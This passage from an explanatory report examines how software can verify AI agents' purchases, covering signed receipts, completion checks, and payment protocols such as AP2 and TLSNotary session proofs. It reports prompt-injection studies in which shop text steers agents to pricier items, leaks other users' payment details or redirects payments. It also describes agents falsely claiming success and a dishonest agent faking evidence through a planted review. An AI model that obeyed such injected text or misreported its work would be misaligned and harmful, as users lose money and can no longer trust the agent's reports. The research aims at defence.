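A short validity period forces the verifier to request a new status regularly. With fifteen-minute statuses, an order that stays open for three days needs 288 signatures. Producing them takes about an eighth of a second of computing at Figuera's speed, so the main problem is reliability. If the shop's server goes down for twenty minutes, valid orders will look unconfirmed. A fifteen-minute status can also be wrong for almost fifteen minutes.

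The shop could also sign a cancellation notice and send it out. The verifier then doesn't have to keep asking, but it can't conclude anything from not receiving a notice, which may have been lost or held back by the agent. The shop should therefore send the notice straight to the user's software. Publishing it in a log doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Figuera points out, a log can prove that it contains a given receipt, but not that it returned every receipt that matched a query. Farley's draft lets a signer link its receipts into a chain, in which each contains the hash of the one before. Removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last one can't be detected, and a cancellation is usually last. Farley therefore proposes that the signer sign the number of receipts and the final hash and store them where nobody can delete them later. For a kettle, a fresh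 query to the shop is simpler and works as well.

### From a valid receipt to a finished task

If the user asked the agent to compare ten shops, buy the kettle from the cheapest and file the expense, a valid receipt proves only the purchase. Two designs from August 2026 address how software should decide that a whole task is finished.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls his method evidence-carrying termination. It uses three documents. The *contract* lists what the final answer must contain and what evidence each part needs, and the agent doesn't write it. The *ledger* records every tool call, with hashes of the request and response, whether the call succeeded, and what it was about. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a *certificate* that gives each claimed value, the ledger entries behind it and the calculation that produced it. A program then checks that:

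- the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger,
- every required claim is there,
- each cited entry exists, records a successful call and concerns the right thing and date,
- repeating the calculation gives the claimed value.

If anything fails, including the program itself, the agent has to continue. Suppose the agent visits only three shops but claims that €55 was the lowest price among ten. The program rejects the claim because the contract requires ten prices and the ledger contains three.

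Liu first tested evidence-carrying termination on recorded situations from artificial data-retrieval tasks, into which he had introduced faults such as a missing claim or a reference to a call that never happened. It did not let the agent stop in any of the 288 faulty situations. A checking component from existing agent software let the agent stop in 252, the same number as a rule that accepted the agent's "done" without checking. A language model that read the whole record let it stop in 56, but also kept it from stopping in 18 of 36 situations where the work was complete. As Liu acknowledges, he chose faults that match the checks, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

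His second test, with live agents, is more informative. In 66 runs that started with evidence missing, agents never stopped too early under Liu's method, but did so in 40 runs under the existing software. They also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 against 92. Liu's method used about 4,650 more tokens per run, took about 2.3 seconds longer and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. The tasks were synthetic, the agents used one model setup, and only 22 tasks entered the main analysis.

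Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, deal with tasks that change something in the world, such as payments. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract, and a program checks that the contract is consistent. The contract contains obligations, which are *hard* if the task can't be complete without them. After each action, the system issues an "effect receipt" only if four conditions hold: the call matched what the system had authorised, the tool reported success, the contract's observable conditions are met, and the evidence for details such as the recipient is still valid. The receipt changes the obligation's state to VERIFIED. At the end, a final-answer gate applies this rule:

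accept "task complete" ⇔ for every hard obligation *o*, state(*o*) ∈ {VERIFIED, WAIVED}

An obligation can be WAIVED only under an exemption written into the contract. The gate stays closed if the purchase has a receipt but the expense has not been filed.

To test this part, Liao and colleagues built 126 cases from 21 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking work. In 87 of them, they made a tool fail, changed the details of a call, or had the agent claim success too early. The full system accepted none of the false completions. Without effect receipts, it accepted 58.2%. Without the gate, it accepted all of them, because nothing stopped the agent from declaring success even though the receipts detected every failed action. On the main benchmark, the model still claimed success prematurely at a rate of 9.8%, but the system didn't rely on its claims. Agents completed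 80.7% of ordinary tasks with TraceGrant, compared with 85.3% without it, and took about a third longer.

Neither design uses a shop's signature. In both, software on the user's side writes the records, and Liu notes that a malicious recorder could invent a consistent ledger. Either system could also record a forged success message, like the ones Yin and colleagues returned to their browser agents, as a successful call. Combining signed receipts with either design seems straightforward. The shop's receipt would count as evidence for the purchase only if it passed the ten steps above, and the other obligations would still rely on whatever evidence is available.

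### Conditions that no receipt covers

A completion check can be no better than its contract. Liao and colleagues attacked their own system 100 times with full knowledge of how it worked, and two attacks succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill after the attacker had replaced the account number in the file. In the other, the agent was asked to adjust a rent payment after reading a landlord's notice, to which the attacker had added a new account. The contract covered the amount and the transaction number but not the recipient, because the payment tool treated the recipient as optional. Both times the money went to the attacker, and the system issued a correct receipt for the payment. A contract for buying a kettle has the same weakness if it omits the delivery address.

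Those omissions were accidents, but some conditions are hard to put into a contract at all. If the user asks for "a good kettle", no field in the receipt corresponds to "good", and the shop couldn't usefully sign one. If the contract leaves the word out, Liu's method will still let the agent stop, and the user may never learn that nobody checked whether the kettle was good. TraceGrant's results are encouraging, since none of the 97 contracts that its language model wrote was looser than the version human annotators had prepared. But those contracts were for AgentDojo tasks, each of which comes with a program that decides whether it succeeded, so we can learn little from them about wishes that no program can check.

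Before the agent starts, the user can replace "good" with something checkable, such as a particular kettle model, or an average rating of at least 4.5 from 200 or more reviews on a named site. The agent can then supply evidence for the rating, though this proves only that the kettle has good reviews. If she would rather judge the kettle herself, the contract should list "good" as an open condition that only she can close. Delivery by Friday must also stay open, because on Tuesday the shop can only sign a promised date.

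The verifier should therefore report which conditions are proven, which have failed and which have not yet been checked. On Tuesday afternoon, it would report that the shop has accepted an order for one KX-200 and charged €55, that delivery is still pending, and that nobody has checked whether the kettle is any good.

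## Signed purchase records in the agent payment protocols

Any shop could sign a receipt like the one above today, but the user's software could read it only if both sides had agreed on the format. Several groups of companies are writing such formats for agents' purchases. AP2 specifies the most complete set of signed documents, with the user's permission before the purchase and receipts from the shop and the payment processor after it. AP2's current version appears to be 0.2, from April 2026.

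### Buying the kettle with the user present

When the user is present, she approves the finished cart herself. The agent puts one KX-200 in a cart and asks to check out, and the shop returns the contents of the cart as a signed text, which AP2 calls the `checkout_jwt`. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a standard format for signed data.) AP2 leaves the contents of the cart and the way the agent communicates with the shop to other protocols, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open protocol for catalogues, carts and orders. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the firm that runs the agent to check the shop's signature before showing the user the cart. The user could later use the signed cart to prove that the shop offered her the kettle for €55, but not that she bought it.

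The agent then drafts two mandates. The trusted surface displays them and asks the user to confirm, for example with a fingerprint. The Checkout Mandate, which goes to the shop, contains the signed cart and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and the same hash. It goes to the *credential provider*, typically a digital wallet that holds the user's cards, and sometimes to the card network. These firms can check that the user approved a payment of €55 to this shop for one particular cart, without learning that the cart contains a kettle.

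AP2 allows two kinds of key for signing the mandates. If the user has a credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, such as her bank, the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. Otherwise, the agent's provider signs with its own key after she confirms. The second method is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the provider recorded her approval. If she denies approving a purchase, the evidence against her comes from the firm whose agent made the purchase.

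The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, which the agent sends to the shop together with the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the cart in the mandate is the one it signed, and passes the token to its payment processor. The processor checks that the token belongs to that cart. If everything is in order, the processor signs a Payment Receipt and the shop signs a Checkout Receipt. Hashes connect all these documents:

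```
hash(signed cart)             = checkout_hash   in the Checkout Mandate
                              = transaction_id  in the Payment Mandate
hash(closed Checkout Mandate) = reference       in the Checkout Receipt
hash(closed Payment Mandate)  = reference       in the Payment Receipt
```

The receipts contain very little themselves, so they depend on these links. A successful Checkout Receipt has the signer's name, the time, the status, the mandate's hash and an order number. The Payment Receipt has payment identifiers instead of the order number. Neither includes the product, the price or the buyer, so the user's software has to get those from the mandates and the cart. The mandate's hash also serves as a nonce, because a receipt from an earlier purchase refers to that purchase's mandate. The only statuses are "Success" and "Error", so the receipt can't show whether the shop has collected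 the money or only reserved it.

With both receipts and the documents behind them, the user can prove that the shop accepted her order for the kettle and that the processor reported a successful payment. But AP2 has the shop send the Checkout Receipt to the agent, so she has to rely on the agent to get it. The Payment Receipt also goes to the wallet, so she can get that one without the agent. It is safest to have ordinary software fetch the Checkout Receipt directly from the shop.

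AP2's specification notes that an ordinary web checkout can often replace this process when the user is present for the purchase, since she sees and approves the cart anyway.

### Buying it while she is at work

If the user is away, nobody she trusts looks at the cart before the agent pays. Instead, the shop and the wallet compare the agent's choice with the limits she approved in the morning. These limits are in two open mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and the agent signs a closed version of each. The shop checks that it is one of the permitted shops and that the cart contains the permitted items in the right quantity. The wallet checks the payee, the card and the amount, so it enforces the €60 limit but can't check which item the agent is buying.

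Each of them sees only the limits it needs for its own checks. If the user permitted three shops, for example, the agent reveals the name of the shop it is buying from and shows the other two only as hashes.

The signed limits give the user evidence against the firms that should have enforced them. Suppose her open Payment Mandate has a limit of €60, but the agent buys a €75 kettle and the wallet pays. The closed Payment Mandate has an amount of €75 and the Payment Receipt records a success, so she can show that the wallet approved a payment it should have rejected. But if the agent buys a bad kettle within her limits, the same documents show that everyone followed the rules.

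The user's software could add a custom limit for the Friday deadline, but AP2 requires the shop to treat a limit it doesn't recognise as violated. The shop then has to refuse the order, though it can ask the user to come back and approve the cart herself. This is the right rule, because limits would be useless if shops could ignore the ones they didn't recognise. But until many shops support a delivery limit, adding one will mostly block purchases. Even then, a shop could check the deadline only against its own promised delivery date.

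Some of the existing limits also need clearer definitions. AP2 gives payment amounts in cents and defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. The description of the budget limit, which caps total spending across repeated purchases, doesn't give a unit. If the user's software writes a €60 budget as 6000 and the wallet reads that as euros, the agent can spend €6,000.

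### Why the cart's signature must be unpredictable

AP2 bans deterministic signature methods, which always produce the same signature for the same message, because they would let a snoop identify a cart by getting the shop to sign an identical one. It bans Ed25519, for example, but permits ECDSA, which normally uses a new random number for each signature.

However, a shop could use a permitted signature method and still produce identical hashes for identical carts if its software uses a deterministic form of ECDSA. RFC 6979, an internet specification from 2013, defines such a form, and some software libraries use it by default.

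A different part of AP2's documentation has a better rule that permits a deterministic method if the shop puts a sufficiently random value in the cart. UCP notes that the two rules conflict and argues that its own carts are safe under the looser one because each has a unique session number. This seems right, since a snoop can't compute the shop's signature and the shop won't sign a cart with that session number for anyone else. Until AP2 settles on one rule, though, software that enforces the stricter one may reject carts from shops that rely on the session number.

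### Why a second open mandate has to wait

The user wants one kettle, but the agent could use her permission at two shops at once. Each shop would receive a valid mandate for one kettle and neither could see the other's order, so two kettles would arrive. AP2 therefore forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one.

Suppose the first shop has sold its last kettle. It signs a receipt with an error, and the agent may try elsewhere. If the connection drops instead, the agent has no rejection and has to ask that shop what happened. Waiting for the mandate to expire isn't enough, because expiry prevents new orders but doesn't cancel an order that the shop has already accepted. (The sample mandates in AP2's documentation expire after an hour.)

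This rule is weak because it applies to the language model, the least trusted party in AP2. AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent *prompt injection*, in which outside text manipulates a model, and it tells implementers to treat every model as a potential attacker. Yet one sentence gives the duty to avoid overlapping mandates to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which means the model. That is probably a slip, because the implementation notes suggest that conventional code should check every mandate before the agent's key signs it.

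Wallets and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. It should require at least the wallet to do so, because the wallet is outside the agent's control and can detect when two payments made through it use the same open mandate.

### What the dispute checks establish

If the user and the shop disagree later, AP2 prescribes the following checks on the documents:

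- The Checkout Mandate passes the same tests that the shop should have applied, including any limits.
- The hash of the signed cart, computed afresh, matches the one in the Checkout Mandate.
- The Payment Mandate belongs to the same cart.
- Each receipt contains the hash of its own closed mandate.

After that, the documents can be evidence of what each party, including the user, saw. In the kettle case, they would show that the shop offered one KX-200 for €55, that the user approved this cart or set limits that it satisfied, and that the shop and the processor accepted.

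This list doesn't spell out everything an adjudicator would need to do. The adjudicator would also need to check the receipts' statuses and their signatures, since anyone can copy a mandate's hash into a false receipt. The adjudicator would be wise to compare the amount in the Payment Mandate with the cart total too, because a shared hash proves that the two documents belong together but not that their amounts match.

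AP2 doesn't specify who wins the dispute, how long the parties must keep their records, or how the user gets copies. It lists parties that may be able to supply the documents, such as the agent, the shop, the wallet and the processor, but not the user. She should therefore have her software save everything when she buys the kettle, particularly if the dispute might be with her agent's provider.

The evidence also ends when the shop accepts the order. Neither receipt has a field for shipment or delivery. The closest thing in AP2's documentation is a sample cart in which the shop signs the words "Standard Shipping" and "30-day returns". These are not required fields, and a shop that signs them is only stating its terms before payment. The execution date in the mandates is the date of the payment. A shop may add its own fields to a receipt, including a promised delivery date, but it normally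 issues the receipt before the parcel leaves, and AP2 defines no later document for dispatch, delivery, cancellation or refund. If a toaster arrives instead of a kettle, the user can prove that the shop owed her a kettle, but she has no signed evidence of what it sent.

### Other protocols for purchases by agents

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google, deals only with authorisation. A credential provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, that names the key on the user's device. The user then signs with that key either an approval of a final cart, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. If the user has set limits, the agent makes the purchase by signing two more documents, one for the shop and one for the card network, each valid for about five minutes.

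The user's own device signs her approval in both cases, so VI gives better evidence of her wishes than an AP2 mandate signed by the agent's provider. Software can check the amount, the payee and the shop, but it doesn't enforce descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which VI treats as background information. If she wants a red kettle, the limit has to include the product number of a red one. A draft by an outside author, hosted by the IETF, divides VI's limits into what the agent may buy and how it may pay, which leaves no obvious place for a delivery date. VI has no receipts, and Mastercard puts dispute resolution outside VI's scope.

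UCP combines AP2's mandates with its own messages about carts and orders. Once the shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2 for a purchase, neither may switch back to an unsigned checkout, and the shop must sign every checkout response. That should include the final response, which has the status "completed" and can contain the order details. A signed final response is closer to the kettle receipt in the previous section than AP2's own receipt is, because the signed text includes the items, the total and the currency.

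A separate part of UCP, first published in January 2026, has the shop send order updates, such as "shipped" and "delivered", to the agent's platform. The shop has to sign these updates too. They are the only signed statements about delivery in any of these protocols, but they contain only what the shop knows or claims. They are also harder to keep as evidence than mandates, which, according to UCP, are designed so that anyone can check them months later, even after other software has rewritten the JSON. The signature on an ordinary message, such as a delivery update, covers the raw bytes, so a platform that saves only the update's content, without the original bytes and signature, can't prove later that the shop sent it.

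The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, also has order updates, with statuses such as "shipped" and "fulfilled". In that first version, the shop protects each update with an HMAC, using a key it shares with the agent's platform. The HMAC assures the platform that the update came from the shop but, as with Basu's codes, it would not prove this to a bank or a court. The user does not sign a mandate either. Instead, the platform passes the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

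x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published in May 2025, puts the payment inside a web request. Its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". The agent requests a page or a piece of data, and the server answers with that code and a price. The agent signs a transfer of digital currency and repeats the request with the transfer attached. The server, or a service working for it, checks the transfer and submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The server then sends the data.

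The agent's software often holds the key that signs the transfer, so this signature alone is no better evidence than the agent's own word. The ledger entry is independent evidence that the money moved, but it doesn't show what the money bought, and the core protocol doesn't require the server to sign what it sends in return. These gaps hardly matter for a weather forecast that costs a fraction of a cent and arrives within seconds of payment, but they matter more for a purchase like a kettle, which takes days to arrive.

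| Protocol | Authorisation signed | Order signed | Payment signed | Delivery signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 v0.2 | By the user's key or the agent provider's; also by the agent if the user is absent | By the shop | By the payment processor | No |
| Verifiable Intent v0.1 | By the user's device; also by the agent if the user is absent | No | No | No |
| UCP with AP2 | As in AP2 | By the shop | Left to AP2 | By the shop, in order updates |
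| ACP (September 2025) | No | HMAC only | No | HMAC only |
| x402 (core protocol) | By the paying wallet's key | No | Recorded on a blockchain | No |

No carrier signs anything in any of these protocols.

### Security tests

Published tests of AP2 have mostly examined whether the agent can be manipulated before anyone signs. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as its model. Instructions planted in product data changed the ranking of products every time. Crafted requests typed directly to the agent exposed data from another customer's account in 20% of cases. However, according to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), the test consisted of only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes, and included no comparison with harmless product data.

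Louck and colleagues ran a much larger study. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest shop that could write anything in its product descriptions, and tested the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. In 90% of attempts, the shop's text made the agent fetch another user's payment details. In 56%, the agent put together a cart that didn't match what the user had been shown. The subtlest attack used no instructions, only a single factual claim, about stock for example, and it moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts.

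That attack is the hardest to defend against, because a model trained to ignore instructions from strangers may still accept their factual claims. It worked on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, so training can evidently help. But Louck and colleagues found that resistance wasn't correlated with vendor, price or general ability, so someone choosing an agent has little basis for predicting how well it will resist the attack.

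Suppose the shop's page claims that a new model is about to replace the €55 KX-200, and the agent puts the new one in the cart for €59. Every signature is genuine. If the user's open mandate permits only the KX-200, the shop's check should reject the cart, but the shop running that check also wrote the misleading page. The user's software can still catch the substitution afterwards by comparing the item with the task. If the mandate permits any of several kettles up to €60, the user pays €4 more than the KX-200 would have cost.

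This is essentially AP2's argument, that the protocol can't stop an agent from choosing badly but the limits in a mandate cap the damage. Louck and colleagues reply that someone has to set those limits. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of limits empty, and AP2's software finds no violation in an empty list. The user does see the cart in that mode, but she may believe the shop's claims, as the agent did. The sample agent for absent users does limit the payee and the amount. In either mode, the agent looks up payment details before a cart or a closed mandate exists, so no limit in a mandate can stop it from requesting another user's details.

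A-VIP, the fix that Louck and colleagues propose, relies mainly on conventional code. The agent can no longer specify whose payment details it wants, so it can't request another user's. The code also compares every line of the cart with the listing that the shop displayed. In their tests, these measures blocked the theft of payment details and the mismatched carts without stopping any legitimate purchase. They can't block the switch to a more expensive product, because that cart matches its listing. A-VIP instead asks the user to confirm any spending she hasn't authorised, which means extra interruptions unless she has stated a budget. The defence looks sensible and seems to add little overhead, but its designers also wrote the benchmark's 1,544 scenarios, so an independent test would be useful.

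Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 more broadly. They divided a purchase into five phases, described five ways to deploy the protocol, and listed 48 threats. They rated eight of these as high risk in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated all eight through five attacks on a system they built themselves. They also presented countermeasures and a scanner that checks a given deployment for the weaknesses. The attacks show that the threats are real, but not how often such attacks would succeed against a live shop with its own fraud controls.

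The study assumed that attackers couldn't forge signatures or get around AP2's hash links. It concluded that, even so, valid mandate signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand. Several of the requirements that Aviv and colleagues set out would also protect the user's evidence. These require each party to do its own checks instead of accepting another's word, a closed mandate to work only once, and the records to survive for later disputes. Earlier research had found that attackers could reuse version 0.1 mandates undetected, and version 0.2 added defences against this.

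### Deployment in late 2026

There is little sign that ordinary shoppers can get these receipts yet. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2 in 2026. The protocol's sample agents use simulated payment providers.

According to Google's AP2 documentation, people can already buy from shops inside Google's AI Mode and Gemini through UCP, while AP2 will become critical "in the near future", when agents start to buy without supervision. UCP's August 2026 release includes the AP2 extension, but the extension takes effect only when both the shop and the agent's platform declare support for it.

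Mastercard said it would build VI into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, "in the coming months". The announcement doesn't show how many purchases use VI today. The VI specification was still a first draft in April 2026.

The formats may also change before many shops adopt them. In April, Google said it was donating AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, to make the protocol independent of any one company. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, reported that a FIDO working group would draw on both AP2 and VI to develop specifications for purchases by agents. A common standard would help users in the long run, but the prospect of one gives small shops a good reason to wait. In October 2026, an agent that buys from an ordinary online shop will probably return with a confirmation page and an order number, but no AP2 receipt.

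## Evidence when the shop signs nothing

When an agent buys the kettle from an ordinary shop, the user usually gets a confirmation page and an email. The email can be useful evidence because many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), an internet standard. Anyone can check the signature with a public key that the sender's domain publishes, and an agent with access to the user's inbox can't forge it. But the email has no nonce, so the user's software has to rely on the date and order number to recognise an old one. The signature may also belong to a mailing company that works for the shop. The domain's owner can replace the published key at any time, so the software should check the signature when the email arrives and keep a copy of the key.

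The confirmation page has no signature, even though it arrives over an encrypted connection.

### Why an encrypted page proves nothing to others

Browsers and shops encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security). At the start of a connection, the two sides exchange values from which both calculate the same secret session keys. The shop's server signs its part of this exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, which lets the browser verify that it has reached the real shop. The server signs nothing after that, but each side encrypts its messages with the session keys and adds a *tag*, a short code computed from the message and a key, which lets the other side detect changes.

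The tags have the same weakness as Basu's HMACs, because anyone who can check a tag can also compute one. The agent's software needs the session keys to read the page. With those keys, it can also write its own page reporting an order for one KX-200, encrypt it and give it a valid tag. Even a complete recording of the connection, including the keys, would prove only that someone connected to the shop's server, and a screenshot is easier to fake than a recording.

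The user may not need transferable proof. If the order is on her own account with the shop, her software can log in and read the order page without involving the agent, which is easier and safer than the methods described below. This doesn't work if the agent bought the kettle through its provider's account, and an employer who reimburses the purchase can't log in as the user. In those cases, the verifier has to rely on evidence that passes through the agent.

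### Session proofs step by step

In a session proof, the agent can't fake the page because it holds only part of the session keys while the connection is open. A second party, usually called the notary, holds the rest. The best-known software for this, from the open-source project TLSNotary, uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other.

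To prove that the kettle order exists, the agent's software and the notary would do the following:

1. They open a TLS connection to the shop together. To the shop, they look like one ordinary browser. As TLSNotary's *how it works* explains, each of them gets a share of the session keys and neither knows a full key.
2. The agent's software writes a request for the order page. The two encrypt it and compute its tag jointly, so the notary never sees the login details in the request.
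3. The shop returns the encrypted page. The agent's software commits to it, which means that it fixes the data in a way it can't change later.
4. The agent's software then gets what it needs to decrypt the page. It proves to the notary that the text it has committed to matches what the shop sent, without showing the text.
5. The notary signs a short commitment to the whole session.
6. The agent's software reveals selected lines, such as the order number, the item and the total, and hides the rest. The verifier checks the notary's signature, the shop's identity, and that the revealed lines match the commitment.

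The tag illustrates how two parties can use a key that neither of them has. AES-GCM, a very common encryption method on the web, divides the encrypted message into blocks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. Leaving out some header data, the tag is

tag = *C*₁·*H*ⁿ + *C*₂·*H*ⁿ⁻¹ + … + *C*ₙ·*H* + *M*

Here *H* is a secret number derived from the session key, *M* is a secret mask that changes with every message, and addition and multiplication follow special rules for 128-bit blocks. Suppose that for each power of *H*, the agent's software holds a number *a*ᵢ and the notary holds a number *b*ᵢ, so that *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ = *H*ⁱ. Suppose they also split *M* in the same way. Each puts its own numbers into the formula, and the two results add up to the correct tag without either party learning *H*.

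Step 3 must come before step 4. If the agent's software had *H* and *M* before it committed to the page, it could substitute a page of its own and compute a matching tag.

DECO, a protocol that Fan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, follows the same order. The prover, here the agent's software, commits to the session data before the verifier reveals its share of the key that authenticates the data. Besides letting the prover choose which lines to reveal, DECO supports zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent's software could use one to prove that the kettle cost no more than €60 without disclosing the price.

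### What the verifier must ask to see

A session proof shows that the shop's server sent certain text. Such a proof would have exposed the forged success messages in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't help if the shop's page is wrong.

Letting the agent hide lines also creates a risk, because it could reveal the order number, the item and the price but hide the status "cancelled". The verifier therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the page it needs to see, and reject the proof if any of them is missing.

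The verifier also has to check which page the agent requested. Many shops publish customer reviews on the same domain as their order pages. A dishonest agent could post a review that reads "Order K-20417 accepted, one KX-200, €55", load the page, and reveal only that sentence, which the shop's server did send. To prevent this, the verifier should require the page's address and enough of the surrounding code to show that the text comes from the order record.

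An ordinary order page has no field for the verifier's nonce either. If the checkout has a field for a customer reference or a delivery note, the agent can put the nonce there, and the order page may display it later. Otherwise, the verifier has to compare the order date with the time of the task and keep a list of order numbers it has already accepted.

### Trusting the notary

If the user's own software takes part in the session as the second party, she doesn't need to trust anyone else to keep the agent from forging the page. TLSNotary's claim in its documentation that the protocol has no trust assumptions is true in this situation. But her software has to be online while the agent loads the page, and only she can be sure that the proof is real. An employer who sees it a week later has to trust whoever acted as the second party. Most uses therefore need a separate notary, and TLSNotary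 warns that a verifier who didn't take part must trust the notary's neutrality.

The agent and the notary together have the complete keys, so if they collude they can forge any page. A dishonest notary could also act alone, by opening its own connection to the shop and signing a false account of what came back. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which applies session proofs to agents' calls, avoids the problem by assuming that the notary is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol but may try to read the data. That assumption is reasonable if the notary has a reputation to lose, but poor if the agent's operator chose the notary or runs it.

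A verifier can require proofs from several notaries, so that the agent would have to collude with all of them to cheat. Each notary has to take part in a separate session, and repeating the checkout for each one could place duplicate orders. The agent should therefore wait until after the purchase and notarise the order page, which it can load as often as necessary.

TLSNotary now also has a *Proxy Mode*, which relies on a different assumption. The agent's software has the full session keys, but its connection to the shop runs through the verifier, which records the encrypted traffic. The agent can't change that recording afterwards and has to prove that the lines it reveals match it. If the user runs the proxy herself, the agent can't forge data by colluding with the proxy's operator. But an attacker can still deceive her by redirecting the proxy's connection to a computer posing as the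 shop. This is difficult for an outsider if the proxy is in a well-run data centre, but it may be much easier if the proxy runs on a network that the agent's operator controls.

### The cost of a session proof

The main drawback is the amount of data the agent's software and the notary must exchange, because joint encryption takes far more data than ordinary encryption. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) says that the second mode, added in April 2026 to address this, makes verification faster and needs much less data. However, TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) notes that the faster mode is not always the better choice.

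The MPC mode has also become faster. TLSNotary (2026) reported that a January 2026 release took 8% to 16% less time than the previous one over simulated cable, fibre and 5G connections. Those tests ran on a rented server with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, considerably more than a phone has. How long a session takes depends on bandwidth, delay and page size, according to TLSNotary (2025). The exchange with the notary takes place while the connection to the shop is open, so the shop's server may close the connection if the exchange takes too long. A short order page is therefore a much better target than a checkout with many large pages.

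In May 2026, the software was still a pre-release version. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation research group that develops it, planned a production-ready version for the second half of the year. PSE had paused work on support for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, so the method depends on shops that still accept TLS 1.2. Most do, but a shop could unintentionally block the notary by turning off TLS 1.2.

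### TessPay's proof of task execution

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) is a design for a payment system that pays an agent only after the agent proves that it did its job. The proof, called a Proof of Task Execution, is a set of evidence produced mostly with TLSNotary.

Before the task starts, an "agent contract" specifies which evidence the agent has to supply, such as an order receipt for a purchase. TLSNotary then produces proofs of the message that assigns the task, the agent's calls to its language model, and its calls to outside services such as the shop. A group of validators checks these proofs and has to agree on the result. The system combines the proofs with a signed token containing a hash of the agent's instructions and tool settings, and with a report from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest which program it is running.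 A single hash of the combined evidence goes onto a blockchain, where the program that holds the payment can refer to it.

The proof of the call to the shop matters most for the kettle. The proof of the model call shows only what the model wrote, and the proof of the assignment shows only that someone gave the agent a task.

The system requires more evidence for more expensive purchases. Below $10, it may replace the full TLSNotary session with a simpler check, because running a session for every tiny payment would be inefficient. From $10 to $1,000, a range that includes the kettle, every transaction needs a session, and Goenka and colleagues expect processing to take "seconds to minutes". Above $1,000, the system requires several notaries or an additional hardware report. This scale is sensible, but a single dishonest notary could approve a false proof for any purchase up to $1,000.

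Goenka and colleagues did not measure any of this. Their security evaluation argues that the design would stop four attacks: a fake deposit, a payout without proof, a break-in at the system that coordinates tasks, and the reuse of a signature from a test network. All four concern how the money is handled, and none involves a notary that colludes with the agent or an agent that hides the line with the cancellation. They also describe how a shopping agent and an investment agent would use the system, but report no trial of either, so there is no evidence yet about how often the system would accept a false proof or reject a real one.

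Their defence against prompt injection is also weaker than they suggest. They run the agent in a trusted execution environment and treat the hardware report as protection against manipulated text. The report can show that nobody altered the program, but an unaltered agent can still read a malicious product page and buy the wrong kettle.

### Recording the agent's calls

A *recorder* is a service that runs or observes the agent's calls and signs a record of them. If the agent buys the kettle through a recorder, the recorder opens the connection to the shop, checks the shop's certificate, sends the order and signs a copy of the response. This needs no joint encryption and works with any version of TLS.

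The recorder can read everything that passes through it, including passwords and card details, whereas a notary in MPC mode receives only encrypted data. Someone who is given the evidence later has to trust whichever one signed it not to have signed a false account. The notary's main advantage is therefore privacy, and a recorder is more practical if the user already trusts its operator with her data.

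The tool receipts that Basu proposed in March 2026 are a simple form of recording in which the agent's own runtime keeps the records. The runtime uses them to detect invented calls and to check the model's descriptions of real ones. If an email search returns three messages, the runtime records that number, so a response that gives the count as five fails the check. On Basu's benchmark, the system detected 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response.

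The published design has a gap that an implementer should close. Basu's formula computes a receipt's code from the receipt's ID, the tool's name, the hashes of the input and output, and the time. It leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, such as names and prices, which the checking software compares with the model's claims. Changing the number of results would therefore not invalidate the code, although Basu writes that it would. Someone who can edit the stored receipts could also change €75 to €55 in the facts, and the code would still be valid. Only a comparison with the original output would reveal the change.

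The runtime also can't make receipts for an outside agent whose calls it doesn't control. For that case, Basu suggests having the user's software open every web page the agent cites and check its contents. This caught 78.4% of the invented sources in his tests. It would work for the kettle only if the user's software could open the order page without the agent's login.

### Logs that the agent's operator signs

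If the firm that runs the agent also runs the recorder and holds its key, the user must again rely on the firm's word. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, calls this the first-party evidence problem. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture for entering signed statements in a log that others can inspect. The August 2026 draft defines how a signed record of an agent's action can become such a statement.

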